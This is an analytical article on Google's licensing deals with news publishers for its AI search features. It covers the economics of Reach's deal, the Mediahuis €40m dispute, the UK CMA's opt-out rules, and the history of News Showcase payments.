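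Google has never accepted that its summaries are the problem. Nolan (2025), in Fortune, said the company had "continually brushed off" such concerns. Google points to the billions of clicks it still sends to websites and argues that visits from AI Overviews are of higher quality. This is reasonable in principle, since someone who has read a summary and still clicks is probably interested, and may stay longer or even subscribe. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) reports a related argument from the platforms, that summaries complement publishers' sites instead of replacing them, but its own 15% estimate for Wikipedia suggests otherwise.

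Agarwal and Sen reported in ProMarket that the remaining visits were no more valuable than before, so they did not make up for the missing ones. In *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, they also found that people were no more satisfied with their searches when they saw the summaries. Their preliminary results for AI Mode suggest an even larger loss of clicks. Since Google is merging AI Mode with ordinary search, a publisher that signs a two-year contract should expect the loss to grow before the contract ends.

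Google would have a stronger case if it argued about what caused the traffic losses. Reach's loss of Google traffic in 2025 came mostly from Discover, while its search visits held up, and some readers have moved to video and social media for their own reasons. Only Google has data on how often people click through to news sites from the same searches with and without a summary, and it could settle much of the argument by publishing that data.

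### The sums that have come out

Ponsford's August article gives the only figure for the British deals. It said, without naming a source, that the Guardian and the Financial Times were earning "single figure millions" a year from them. That could mean anything from £1m to £9m, and even £9m would not support a large newsroom by itself.

On 17 November 2026 the Belgian investigative news site Apache reported a much larger sum, a secret €40m deal between Google and the newspaper group Mediahuis. Cochez, who had seen an internal policy document, wrote in *Mediahuis ontving via geheime deal 40 miljoen euro van Google* (2026) that the money was meant to compensate for copyright breaches by AI bots. The story embarrassed Mediahuis because its chief executive had recently given the opposite impression and called for more government support in the fight with Google. Mediahuis also belongs to Standards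 for Publisher Usage Rights (SPUR), a UK-based coalition that wants common terms for AI companies' use of journalism. Its rival DPG Media followed it into the coalition in October, as de Goeij reported in *Na Mediahuis treedt ook DPG Media toe tot de SPUR-coalitie* (2026).

Mediahuis replied that the €40m was only for the use of its journalism in News Showcase. Six days after the first story, Cochez (2026) wrote in *Mediahuis doet waarheid over deal met Google geweld aan* that this reply conflicted with the internal document.

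Both accounts may be partly true. The contract could be a Showcase agreement on paper while the managers who approved it regard the money as compensation for AI copying, and they might well say so in an internal policy document. If so, the case is evidence of what Google's payments are for, but poor evidence of the price of an AI licence. The €40m isn't an AI payment if Mediahuis is right, and if Apache is right, at least part of it is a one-time payment for what Google or others had already copied.

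The length of the contract matters just as much. Over two years, €40m would be €20m a year, well above anything reported in Britain. Over five years, it would be €8m a year, in the same range as the payments to the Guardian and the Financial Times. Mediahuis also publishes many newspapers, so a fair comparison with a single British title would require dividing the annual figure among them.

On 27 November the Flemish journalists' union, the Vlaamse Vereniging voor Journalisten (VVJ), called on media companies to be open about their deals with big tech. It argued that groups as large as Mediahuis and DPG have a responsibility to society that they should not set aside in secret agreements (Claessens, 2026, *Vlaamse Vereniging voor Journalisten eist transparantie over deals*). The union has a good point. If Mediahuis published only the total payment, the dates and the uses the contract permits,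 it could quickly end its dispute with Apache, and smaller publishers would have a price to bargain from.

In a separate trial, known as the contribution pilot, Google pays about 100 publishers when it decides that their content contributed significantly to an answer in AI Overviews, AI Mode or Gemini. The payments give some idea of what Google thinks an article is worth in an AI answer. Keys, citing The Information, reported that at least one large publication had earned more than $1m in total, while smaller ones had received around $50,000 to $60,000 since joining. A few were getting well under $1,000 a month, or less than $12,000 a year, which would not pay for one reporter.

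The sums are small, but paying by contribution has an advantage over a flat fee. If Google answers more questions itself, publishers lose visits, but under the pilot they should also earn more from contributions, roughly when they need the money. A flat fee for two years stays the same however many readers they lose. Reach already has a usage-based agreement with Amazon, which pays each time its Alexa voice assistant or its Nova AI model uses Reach's content, Tobitt reported. The weakness of Google's version is that Google alone decides what counts as a significant contribution.

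### A £3m fee at Reach

The value of Reach's October deal with Google is secret. A guess of £3m a year would be within the range that Ponsford reported for the Guardian and the Financial Times, and would equal 2.3% of Reach's 2025 digital revenue of £128.9m. If digital revenue fell by 8.1% over a full year, as it did in the first quarter of 2026, Reach would lose about £10.4m, and the fee would cover 29% of that loss.

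The first quarter now looks optimistic, and the real fee may be higher or lower. The table shows what share of a year's lost digital revenue Google's payment would cover at three rates of decline.

| Fall in Reach's digital revenue | Loss over a year | Covered by £1m | Covered by £3m | Covered by £9m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1% (first quarter of 2026) | £10.4m | 10% | 29% | 86% |
| 11.4% (first half of 2026) | £14.7m | 7% | 20% | 61% |
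| 14.5% (second quarter of 2026) | £18.7m | 5% | 16% | 48% |

Even £9m, the top of the reported range, would not cover the loss at any of these rates. If the fee stays flat, it would cover a smaller share of the loss each year. After two years of decline at 8.1%, digital revenue would be £20m below its 2025 level, and a £3m fee would cover 15% of the gap.

These figures attribute the whole fall in digital revenue to Google, which overstates its effect, though Reach does blame Google for most of the fall. They also count the whole fee as new money. If some of it replaces a Showcase payment Reach was already getting, only the increase helps offset the lost revenue.

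The fee looks better next to Reach's profits. The company cut its operating costs by 10.3% in the first half of 2026, so its adjusted operating profit fell by only £1.8m, from £44.8m to £43.0m. Half a year of the assumed fee is £1.5m, which would have offset most of that fall. Nearly all of the fee would be profit, because it costs Reach very little to supply articles its reporters have already written. Reach's chief executive has already told staff to expect job cuts and would find the money hard to turn down.

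### What would Reach save by refusing?

Comparing the fee with the total loss shows whether the money makes up for the lost traffic, but it is the wrong way to decide whether to sign, because Reach would lose most of the £10.4m either way. Google would still show summaries above its results, using articles from the BBC or the local paper's competitors, and Discover would still give space to YouTube videos. A publisher that rejects a £3m fee because it doesn't cover a £10.4m loss may still have the whole loss and no fee to offset it.

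The fee should be compared with the part of the loss that refusing the deal would prevent. If turning Google down saved Reach £1m a year in advertising revenue, Reach would be £9.4m worse off after refusing and £7.4m worse off after signing, so signing would leave it £2m better off. If refusing saved £5m, Reach would be better off refusing. The two choices are equal when refusing saves exactly £3m, so the 29% in the first calculation is also the share of the loss that refusing would have to prevent to match the fee.

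Refusing a deal would have to bring Reach a large increase in visits from Google to make up for £3m a year. In the first half of 2026, Reach lost £6.9m of digital revenue along with 40% of its page views. If regained page views earned as much as the lost ones, Reach would need about 15% more page views than it has now to earn an extra £3m a year. Google supplied around 35% of its page views at the start of 2026, and probably supplies less today, so visits from Google would have to rise by about two fifths, or more.

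Agarwal and Sen's experiment implies that if AI Overviews vanished altogether, clicks on the affected searches would rise by about two thirds. If only one publisher refused to let Google use its articles in the summaries, the summaries would still appear without them. Refusing might bring back some readers for an exclusive story that nobody else had matched, but probably very few for a story that every local news site had covered, such as a hosepipe ban. It could even reduce traffic if the publisher also lost its links in the AI answers.

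An industry source who advises large publishers on AI strategy told Ponsford that there is "no upside to saying no", because a competitor with a deal gets both the cash and the small amount of traffic. That is close to right if only traffic is considered and each publisher decides alone. A publisher weighing lost traffic against Google's payment should count only the traffic it could get back.

If the £3m replaces a Showcase fee that Google already pays Reach, only part of it is new money, so it makes up for less of the lost traffic. But if refusing the AI deal would also end the Showcase fee, the deal is harder to refuse, because Reach would be giving up the whole £3m.

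Besides losing traffic, Reach would by signing give up the chance to withhold its articles from training, and perhaps some right to sue. These have value, although they do not appear in its half-year results. In the example where refusing saves £1m, signing leaves Reach £2m a year better off, so it would be selling them for £2m a year.

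## Can a publisher sign and still opt out of Google's AI answers?

A publisher that signs probably can't opt out while its contract runs. Press Gazette reported in July 2026 that publishers with the new deals can't opt out, and the CMA, which created the opt-out, has left Google free to bargain with publishers over whether they use it. A publisher that signs still keeps several other CMA protections, and it should be able to opt out once its contract ends. Publishers have had little data on how useful the opt-out is, so it is hard for them to judge what they lose by giving it up until then.

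### What the CMA ordered

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity. The CMA can then set rules for how the company behaves in that activity, called conduct requirements, without first proving that the company broke competition law. The CMA designated Google in general search in October 2025. Google handles more than 90% of general searches in the UK, according to the CMA's *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026). On 3 June 2026 the CMA imposed its first conduct requirement, which sets rules for Google on publishers' content.

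The binding text, in the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, takes up about two pages. Google must give publishers effective controls to keep the pages that its search crawler collects out of both training and grounding. This applies to AI Overviews and AI Mode, and to Google's AI products outside search, such as Gemini. Two controls cover all of these uses:

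| What the publisher wants to refuse | Control |
|---|---|
| Grounding of AI Overviews and AI Mode | The new setting in Search Console |
| Training of the models behind AI Overviews and AI Mode | Google-Extended |
| Training of Gemini and Google's other AI products | Google-Extended |
| Grounding of Gemini and Google's other AI products | Google-Extended |

Because Google-Extended combines three controls in one, a publisher can't let Gemini look up its articles (known as grounding) while refusing to let Google train on them. The BBC, the Financial Times and the Guardian's owner all asked for separate controls. Google objected that publishers would then free-ride by allowing grounding for the traffic while refusing the training that makes the products possible. In its decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the CMA sided with Google on this point. It also decided against separate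 switches for AI Overviews and AI Mode because it thought they would make the controls too complicated.

Publishers had more success on fine-tuning. The CMA's January proposal had left out the training of Google's search models, and publishers pointed out that Google could fine-tune those models on articles it was no longer allowed to use for grounding. Google replied that a fine-tuning control could make its ordinary rankings worse, because it also used the models to judge a page's relevance. It later told the CMA that it could exclude withheld pages when fine-tuning models used only for AI answers, and the CMA added fine-tuning to the final rule.

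Google also must not penalise a publisher for opting out, for instance by ranking it lower in ordinary results or removing the text under its links. The CMA explains in its notes that this forbids changes meant to push opted-out pages down, but accepts that Google may not be able to control every indirect effect on its rankings. A newspaper that slipped from second place to fifth after opting out would therefore struggle to show that Google had broken the rule. Guardian Media Group asked for continuous outside audits for this reason. The CMA chose to rely on compliance reports from Google, every six months in the first year, though it can commission an outside expert if it becomes concerned.

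Google must take reasonable steps to credit publishers clearly and accurately in AI answers, with a clear way to reach the original page. An earlier draft of the CMA's notes referred to sources that had made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google argued that identifying those sources was inherently difficult, and the CMA dropped the phrase. Google makes a similar judgement in the contribution pilot, which The Information reported three months later. Google may find it easier to make such judgements for a payment scheme it controls than to defend them to a regulator, but the pilot weakens the argument that it can't be done.

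The rule covers AI answers shown to people in the UK, whatever country the publisher is in. Google had until 3 December 2026 to comply and has three more months to let publishers withhold individual pages, according to the CMA's August summary, *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026). The rule runs until 10 October 2030 unless the CMA changes or revokes it.

### Payment can wait

The CMA did not order Google to pay publishers. DMG Media and the consumer group Which? had urged the CMA to speed up its work on fair terms, and some respondents warned that AI Overviews were now so prominent that publishers would not dare to opt out. The CMA answered that the opt-out would strengthen publishers' bargaining position. It said it would bring forward further measures "if needed" to ensure a fair exchange of value.

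The CMA had earlier told publishers that it intended to wait 12 months after imposing the rule before deciding on further action, which would mean June 2027, according to its *Proposed Publisher CR roundtable summary*. The wording of the final decision leaves room for an earlier start, and the CMA linked that wording to the big changes to Search that Google had announced two weeks before. The CMA's later steps on Google search would not make Google pay for journalism. It imposed a rule on fair ranking on 17 June, and in September it consulted on a requirement about users' choices, described in the CMA's *Google's general search services* (2026).

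When the CMA reviews whether the opt-out has worked, it plans to look at deals between Google and publishers, since these could show that Google has more reason to pay. It could therefore count a contract in which a publisher gives up the opt-out as evidence that the opt-out works. That might be correct if the publisher got a good price because it could credibly have left. But the count would also include a publisher that took a small fee because it was afraid to leave. The CMA would need to see the prices and terms to tell these cases apart, and it has the legal power to demand them.

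### The switch in Search Console

In February 2026 Google's Sulina Connal told publishers that letting them leave AI Overviews without affecting their search results was a "huge engineering project", as Tobitt reported. Less than four months later, Google announced that it was testing a control that would allow this. The control took effect on 17 June, at first only for UK sites, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Deep Dive On Google Search Generative AI Controls* (2026). Search Engine Journal's *What opting out of Google’s AI search features means now* reported that it began appearing in July for site owners elsewhere, including one in the United States.

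The control is in Search Console, the free dashboard where site owners see how their pages perform on Google. Owners can include their site in AI search features or exclude it, and Google includes every site by default, according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*. Many publishers wanted Google to exclude sites unless their owners opted in. The CMA would have accepted either default. Will Hayter, who runs its digital markets work, has said that the argument over opting in or out is overblown.

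If the Kent newspaper from the hosepipe example opted out, Google would no longer use its article to write the AI Overview or link to it beside the summary. The article would stay in the list of ordinary results underneath. Google would also leave it out of AI Mode and the AI features in Discover. Google warns that sites that opt out will get no traffic from these features, and promises not to use the choice as a ranking signal elsewhere in Search. The change generally takes a few days.

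The control does not stop training or override choices the site has made in other Google services, such as its advertising and shopping programmes. Google may still use the site's pages to run Search as a whole, for example to help its systems understand the language of queries.

In Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use*, Paul Bannister, chief strategy officer of the advertising company Raptive, compared the toggle to "a light switch while keeping the power plant running". He wanted a way to stop Google from training on publishers' articles and from pulling information out of them to write answers. His complaint is fair about the toggle alone, which doesn't affect training. But a publisher that also switches on Google-Extended should get both things he asked for, as long as Google does what the CMA has ordered.

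A publisher can withdraw only part of its site from Google's AI answers. Any part with its own entry in Search Console inherits the main setting unless the publisher changes it, so a newspaper could take its recipes out and leave its news in. From March 2027 it should also be able to withdraw a single article, such as an exclusive.

### Impressions without clicks

A publisher deciding whether to opt out would want to know how many readers the AI features send it. The day it announced the toggle, Google launched reports on these features for some websites (*Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console*, 2026). The reports count impressions, or how often a site appears in an AI answer, but do not show how many people clicked, which publishers complained about to Digiday that month.

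Suppose the Kent paper appears in 500,000 AI answers a month. If 1% of those appearances led to a click, it would lose 5,000 visits a month by opting out; at 0.2%, it would lose 1,000. The impressions report would show 500,000 in both cases. A head of search at a lifestyle publisher suspected that Google was withholding click data because the numbers were low and would contradict its claims about AI Overviews. Google declined to comment to Digiday beyond its blog post.

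The CMA's rule should fix this. From 3 December 2026, Google has to report impressions, clicks and click-through rates for its AI features separately from ordinary search. It also has to label visits from those features, so publishers can check in their own data whether these readers stay, subscribe or leave at once. In the German article *Google muss ab 3. Dezember Klicks aus AI Overviews in Großbritannien ausweisen*, published a few days before the deadline, Dobler (2026) told website owners to check how much of their audience was in the UK, because the duty covers users there. Even if Google met the deadline, publishers have had only a couple of days of figures, too few to base a decision on.

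The figures will also combine AI Overviews with AI Mode. Most of the news publishers and trade bodies that answered the consultation wanted separate figures, but Google argued that these would mislead because people move so freely between the two. Google may be right about how people behave, but the two could have very different click rates, which a combined figure would hide.

A publisher can use click data to see what it would lose by opting out, but not how many people would click on its ordinary link instead once its article no longer fed the summary. That number could be close to zero because, as one participant told the CMA's roundtable, Google could use a competitor's article. The only way to find out is to opt out and measure the change. For example, a publisher could withdraw its gardening pages for two months, leave its recipes in, and compare how search visits to each section changed.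 This would be better than guessing, but the result would be rough because interest in gardening varies by season.

Publishers have mostly talked about opting out. Phil Andraos, general manager of Reuters Digital, told Digiday that Reuters would evaluate the choice carefully and probably run tests. An unnamed executive said that some big publishers had already blocked Google-Extended, and that others had modelled leaving Google's index altogether. Those interviews took place before the toggle took effect, so nobody could have results from it yet. Published results from an early trial by a large British newspaper would be very useful to other publishers.

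### What do signatories give up?

The evidence that a publisher can't sign a deal and still opt out is thin. In *‘Travesty’ if publishers don’t take up chance to opt out*, published on 8 July, Tobitt (2026) wrote that Google had "reportedly threatened" to exclude publishers from its pilot AI deals if they opted out of AI Overviews. In the online version, those words link to a New York Post story of 26 June. A line under the headline was more definite: "New Google deals mean publishers can't opt out of AI indexing."

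If opting out only disqualifies a publisher from the deal, a signatory can leave the AI answers whenever it likes and lose the money, but if the contract forbids opting out, a signatory that did so would be in breach and might be liable to Google. The difference would be small under the 90-day exit that one publisher described, since the publisher could give notice and then opt out. Without such a clause, a ban could last the full two years. The term "AI indexing" is vague and the article quotes no contract, but the line fits Ponsford's later account, in which the rights Google buys include grounding and AI Mode.

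Google's public promise is about ranking, so withholding payment from a publisher that opts out would not break it. Google would also have a commercial reason to withhold payment if the fee is for articles to use in its AI answers, since it would not want to keep paying a newspaper that has just removed them. That reason is weaker if the fee is for the previews and audio briefings in Google News. A publisher could technically supply those and stay out of AI Overviews, so if Google required both, it would be using the fee to buy inclusion in AI Overviews as well.

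The CMA anticipated this kind of bargaining. In its final note on the rule, it states that Google does not breach the ban on retaliation by negotiating an agreement "in relation to that publisher's use of the controls". Google can therefore pay a publisher not to opt out.

The CMA's opt-out rule protects what it calls Search Content, meaning content that Google collects with Googlebot or another crawler doing the same job. Google's partners may deliver articles through an API instead. The contract would probably determine how Google can use those copies, even though the text is the same as on the newspaper's website. The CMA forbids Google to get around an opt-out by acquiring the pages from other sources, but a publisher that has agreed to send its articles would struggle to argue that Google had done so.

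However, one of the legal purposes the CMA gives for the rule is to prevent Google from "requiring or incentivising" publishers to use its AI features alongside ordinary search. A fee that a publisher receives only if it stays in AI Overviews is an incentive. The CMA presumably thinks this purpose is compatible with the exception for negotiated agreements, since it published both on the same day, but it can update its notes.

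It would be harder to judge a case in which a publisher opted out and then lost a payment it already had, such as its News Showcase fee. That looks more like a punishment than a failed negotiation, but the CMA's examples of penalties all concern a publisher's treatment in ordinary search, and neither the rule nor the notes mention lost fees. The ban on retaliation came into force only on 3 December, so nothing Google said to publishers in June could have breached it.

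### A right sold for two years

The CMA's decision still matters even if signatories can't opt out. Until June 2026 a British publisher had almost nothing to withhold from Google. When it announced the rule, the CMA said the new controls would put news organisations in a stronger position to negotiate content deals. A publisher that agrees to stay in Google's AI answers for two years in return for a fee is using the right roughly as the CMA intended.

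Reach also regains the right to opt out when its contract ends. If that is in October 2028, the CMA's rule will still have two years left. But Reach could not undo any training done on its articles in the meantime, so it will have permanently lost the right to refuse that training for those articles.

However, a publisher that sells its right to opt out today and recovers it in two years could find it too expensive to use by 2028. Some publishers told the CMA that if AI features kept taking over the results page, opting out of them would become equivalent to leaving Google Search. Google's decision to merge AI Mode and AI Overviews with traditional Search makes that more likely.

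Under the rest of the rule, Google still owes signatories the same attribution, ranking protection and engagement data as other publishers. The data may be particularly useful to signatories, because they can compare the fee with their clicks before they renew. Signing also doesn't seem to stop a publisher from lobbying. The Guardian had been a Google partner for weeks when the CMA opened its consultation, and the Guardian's owner still asked for outside audits, more detailed data and a faster timetable.

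It is unknown whether the rule has raised the price of a deal. The Guardian and the Financial Times signed before the CMA imposed it, and Reach's fee is secret. If Reach was paid much more for its size than they were, that would suggest that the opt-out had strengthened its bargaining position.

Cohen and Davies (2026), in *Opt-out remedies will not fix AI overviews*, reject the opt-out as a remedy. The European Union's copyright directive gave publishers a right to refuse the use of their content or demand a fee, but in the consultation they argued that Google's greater bargaining power had undermined it. They wanted mandatory licensing instead. The CMA preferred to see the effects of the opt-out first.

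In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google's use of online content for AI is anticompetitive. The CMA could write a rule as soon as it had designated Google, whereas the Commission would normally have to establish a breach of competition law, or accept commitments from Google, before it could bind the company. The Commission's process is slower, but it can examine what Google has already done, while the CMA's rule applies almost entirely to future conduct. The CMA has said it will take account of what happens in the case. Stuart Forrest, formerly of the magazine publisher Bauer, told Digiday he feared that the Commission would instead copy a weak British opt-out.

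### The case for trying it

On 30 June 2026 a panel at Press Gazette's AI Summit in London urged publishers to experiment. Eugene Huang, a former Google employee who co-founded the AI company Prorata, said it would be a "travesty" if no publisher opted out. Prorata, which sponsored the panel, promises to pay publishers according to how much they contribute to AI answers, so it benefits if they are unhappy with Google. Huang's two main arguments do not depend on this commercial interest.

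The CMA plans to monitor how many publishers use the controls. If almost none do, Forrest expects Google to present that as proof that publishers are content with AI search, when they may only lack data and fear losing ground to competitors. Publishers that opted out and documented the results would give the CMA firmer evidence for deciding whether to act on payment.

Huang also argued that in 18 or 36 months, when traffic may have fallen much further, publishers could feel unable to touch the controls at all. The reasoning is sound if ordinary links keep losing clicks. A site that gets most of its search visits from ordinary results can risk giving up its AI links for a while, but once AI answers supply most of the remaining visits, it could lose half its search audience or more in the same experiment.

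Owen Meredith, who runs public policy at the Daily Mail, also thought publishers should use the opt-out, and expected the CMA's separate rule on fair ranking to help them. Tobitt quoted him as saying that a publisher's article should rank above an AI Overview when it was the most relevant result. If it did, a newspaper that had opted out and had an exclusive would appear at the top of the page, above Google's summary.

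According to the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement*, the requirement covers where Google places ordinary results relative to its AI features. Google has to use objective criteria such as relevance and quality, and apply the same criteria to its own products as to equivalent content from others. But the CMA does not prescribe an order. Google still judges relevance, and it could decide that a summary best serves someone who searches for "hosepipe ban rules". A publisher that opts out because it expects to move above the AI Overview would be taking a considerable risk.

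Josh Muncke, who leads generative AI at The Economist, was more cautious, calling the ruling another way to "test and experiment". He expects publishers to eventually split into those that restrict access to their journalism and draw readers to their own sites, and those that make it available to AI services. The Economist, which relies on subscriptions, can consider the first option more easily than Reach can.

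Testing the opt-out on one section of a site would cost a publisher little, but one that has already signed a deal may no longer be free to do it. Reach announced its deal seven weeks before Google's click data was due. Publishers that are still deciding could collect a few months of that data before signing, and from March they should be able to test the opt-out on individual articles.

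## Why is Google paying, and how long will it go on paying?

Publishers can safely wait for better data only if Google's offer will still be open in a few months, which depends on why Google is making it. Google probably wants to secure articles for its AI answers before courts and regulators raise the price, and to lower the risk of lawsuits over articles it has already used. If that is right, the payments should last about as long as the legal risk does, though some publishers may lose theirs sooner.

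Google doesn't mention legal risk. Google's *400 publications are now partnering with us on our News AI pilot* (2026) attributes the programme to people's information habits, which are "evolving quickly". The company says it pays for delivery and for extra rights to content. Some of this is plausible, since a direct feed can be quicker and more reliable than crawling, and the audio briefings are a real attempt at a new product. But Google doesn't need a promise not to sue to test audio briefings, so if Ponsford is right that the contracts contain one, Google's explanation is incomplete.

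Jason Kint of Digital Content Next told Ponsford that the deals were "the same playbook" as News Showcase, and that Google was trying to "buy some friends" while regulators accuse it of abusing its monopoly. The unnamed source who preferred the term "no-sue deals" said the deals had no product value. This source thinks Google is "renting peace", so the deals will eventually go away.

David Buttle, whose consultancy produced the AOP's traffic forecast, has a slightly different theory. In *Google's AI deals repeat Showcase playbook*, published days after the pilot launched, Buttle (2025) argued that regulators would eventually force Google to give publishers control over how it used their work. In his view, Google was therefore signing contracts to secure the articles for Search and AI before that happened, while officially paying to use them in minor products.

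The two theories have different consequences for a publisher. If Google is paying only to placate publishers, it hardly matters what a newspaper prints, and the payments will stop when the dispute ends. If Google wants the articles, it has a reason to pay for as long as it needs them and publishers can withhold them. Kint and Buttle both work for publishers, but their claims can be partly tested against News Showcase, which has been running for six years.

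### A billion dollars for a corner of Google News

Google launched Showcase on 1 October 2020 and promised publishers $1bn over three years. According to Meyer (2020), in *Why Google’s $1 billion deal with news publishers isn’t the end*, it had spent most of the previous decade fighting demands that it pay for the extracts it displayed. Under Showcase, a publisher chooses stories for a panel in Google News and receives a monthly fee. Newspapers with paywalls also let Google's users read some articles free. Google insisted that it was not paying for links, headlines or short extracts, as doing so would have meant giving in to the demands it had fought.

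Google was facing legal pressure to pay for news in both the EU and Australia. The EU passed its copyright directive in 2019. In April 2020 Australia announced legislation to make Google and Facebook pay for news, and the draft code it published that July required arbitration if the platforms and publishers couldn't agree. Google threatened to leave the country. In February 2021, with the law about to pass, it signed deals with Australia's largest publishers in quick succession and so avoided arbitration with them.

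In *Google News Shh-owcase*, Turvill (2021) collected estimates, mostly from industry sources and press reports, of what publishers were getting. The estimates include related payments, such as funding for video.

| Publisher | Country | Estimated annual payment, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven West Media | Australia | £16m |
| Nine | Australia | £16m |
| ABC | Australia | £13m |
| Reach | UK | £1m to £1.5m |
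| JPI Media | UK | £800,000 |

One source put Google's Australian budget at three times its British one, or six times relative to the size of the economy, since Britain's economy was twice as large. Google told Turvill that it used a consistent formula and that news markets differ. That may explain some of the gap, but one international publisher said Google had offered its Australian arm more than its much larger main edition. A formula based on audience and the number of articles should have produced the opposite result, so Australia's law is a better explanation.

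France is the clearest example of Google paying to avoid disputes. Reuters reported, and a source confirmed to Turvill, that Google had agreed to pay 121 French publishers $76m over three years, of which $66m was for licensing and $10m was for not suing over copyright. Google also said that it had earned less than €6m in a year from clicks on adverts beside news-related searches in France. Its licensing payments, at $22m a year, were about three times that, so this advertising could not have justified them. The €6m does understate what news is worth to Google, because it excludes revenue from people who use Google for all their searches partly because it includes news. French law required Google to negotiate, and in July 2021 the competition authority fined it €500m for failing to do so in good faith, criticising it for building the talks around Showcase.

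Showcase also achieved little as a product. In 2021, Google counted more than 10 million clicks a month on its panels, across about 1,000 publications. If it was spending the full $1bn evenly over three years, each click cost it nearly $3, though it may have been spending more slowly at that stage. Google was also sending publishers 24 billion clicks a month free of charge. One Showcase partner told Turvill that it had received fewer than 100 clicks in a month.

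Two former Google managers have since described the company's motive. Madhav Chinnappa, who spent 13 years working on Google's relations with publishers, told Agência Pública for *‘Renting your enemy’* (2025) that Showcase was an attempt "to protect ourselves" after the European vote. Ludovic Blecher, who ran a Google fund for innovation in news, said the priority had become reducing regulatory risk and keeping payments "affordable". This meant concentrating on the most influential publishers, an approach he called "renting your enemies".

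The contracts suggest that Google wanted more from these deals than a better news app. Reporters on an investigation led by Agência Pública and a Latin American partner saw clauses that let Google end a deal if a country passed a law requiring payment, or if the publisher joined a legal complaint. Some publishers also had to agree that traffic was sufficient payment for Google's use of their work in search. Google dropped that wording in Germany after the competition regulator there investigated, but kept it in other countries.

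### Did the money stop when the threat eased?

The evidence is strong that Google pays more under legal pressure, but much weaker that it stops paying when the pressure eases, because no country offers a clear test of this.

Google launched Showcase in Canada in October 2021, six months before the government introduced a bill to make platforms pay for news. When the bill became law in June 2023, Google ended its contracts with all 11 partners, even though the legal pressure to pay had not eased. Google later agreed to pay Canadian news organisations about C$100m a year in exchange for an exemption from the law's bargaining process, so publishers there continued to get money from Google. Canada therefore shows that Showcase was a substitute for legislation, which Google no longer needed once the law passed.

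In Australia, the deals had kept Google out of arbitration, so it no longer faced an immediate threat. In June 2025 it dropped 24 smaller publishers three years into contracts that could have run for five. "There was no notice," one person with knowledge of the decision told Agência Pública. The cuts support the pessimists, but Google also renewed more than 50 Australian deals. It also made the cuts while the government was preparing a new law on payment for news. If Google were simply adjusting its spending to the legal threat, it would have had reason not to anger two dozen publishers then. It may have judged that these 24 could do it little harm, which would fit Blecher's description, but Google's reasons are not public.

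Evidence from Indonesia suggests the opposite. Google withheld part of its payments there until it was satisfied with the rules under discussion. After the rules became law in 2024, it kept signing deals with publishers, including small ones.

Google has also paid British publishers for longer than it first promised. Its three-year pledge ran out in 2023, yet Showcase had 2,800 publications worldwide in August 2026, up from 200 at launch. Ponsford reports that national publishers and the bigger regional groups have been getting more than £1m a year each. Google did not tell him its total spending, so it could be paying more publishers less money. Facebook has withdrawn entirely from its own programme of news payments, according to Columbia Journalism Review. But legal pressure on Google in Britain has grown since 2020, with a new competition law and then the CMA's decisions, so the British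 payments can't show what Google would do if that pressure went away.

### This time Google needs the articles

The AI deals could be valuable to Google even if Showcase had almost no value to it, which weakens the comparison between them. In 2020 Google already had the headlines and links it needed for free, and the Showcase panels added little. Its AI answers depend on the articles themselves, which British publishers have been able to withhold since June 2026.

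That makes Buttle's theory more convincing than the idea that Google is only paying for temporary peace. He expected regulators to impose controls on Google "after a long and protracted fight". The CMA did so within six months of his article, and the reported contracts cover the same uses that its rule lets publishers refuse. The timing of the pilot is weaker evidence for his theory than it looks. Google launched it in the same week that the European Commission opened its investigation into AI Overviews, but had been approaching publishers since at least the previous July, so the investigation can't have prompted the talks. Google did already know, though, that regulators were interested.

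Google may already have had some of these rights. Every Showcase contract that Agência Pública obtained let the company "otherwise use" the publisher's content in connection with its products and services. Corint Media, which represents about a third of the German media, asked Google either to remove the clause or to confirm that it wouldn't use it to justify AI training. Google refused. A former Google executive thought it unlikely that the company would rely on the clause, because licences for AI training are usually much more specific. The new contracts also suggest that Google isn't relying on it, since the company would have less reason to pay for new rights if it were confident that the old wording covered AI.

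### What Google will and won't pay for

Roxanne Carter, who leads Google's policy work on copyright and AI, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 13 January 2026 that Google should not have to license freely available web content for training. On this view, training finds statistical patterns in huge amounts of text and does not store articles to reproduce them. But the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2026) also records Carter saying that Google "absolutely" should make deals for access to material it can't freely collect, such as archives and specialised datasets.

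By that standard, the Financial Times, which keeps most of its journalism behind a paywall, has more to sell than Reach, whose websites are mostly free. Reach's best asset might be old newspapers that have never been online, which would explain why Piers North mentioned the archives when announcing its deal. Carter's examples also included content whose owner had opted it out of training. A newspaper with a free website can therefore use Google-Extended to move its articles from the content Google expects to use without paying to the content it says it might pay for. That is a good reason to opt out before negotiating, although it doesn't oblige Google to make an offer.

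Carter was less forthcoming about AI Overviews. When the committee's chair asked whether publishers could opt out of them, Carter said discussions with the CMA were continuing. Digiday's *The Rundown* concluded that Google was still unwilling to treat AI Overviews as a use of journalism it should pay for. This fairly described Google's practice in Britain, although the question Carter had dodged was about opting out, not payment. At the end of the session, Carter said it was "not a question of that we won't pay" and that Google needed certainty about what it was paying for (Tobitt 2026, *Google IP boss*).

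In the EU, Google already pays for something very similar. *Google's ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*, a June 2026 post by Erickson, describes a programme called Extended News Previews, through which Google pays more than 5,500 European publications to display their content in Search, "including in Search generative AI features". The EU's directive, which Britain never adopted, gives publishers a right over such uses. The programme is therefore the best evidence that Google's refusal to pay depends more on local law than on principle. It is a poor guide to what an AI Overview is worth, though, because Google may have added AI features to an existing scheme without increasing the fees.

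*A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, Google's June 2026 policy paper, says that AI companies should recognise rights holders' "desires" for beneficial arrangements and that Google is "exploring" models for them. It gives two examples, neither of which involves a duty to pay: a trial with websites that help to ground AI answers, and deals for specialised content that isn't public. Press Gazette's headline, that Google accepted the need for a "new value exchange" with publishers, went further than the paper did.

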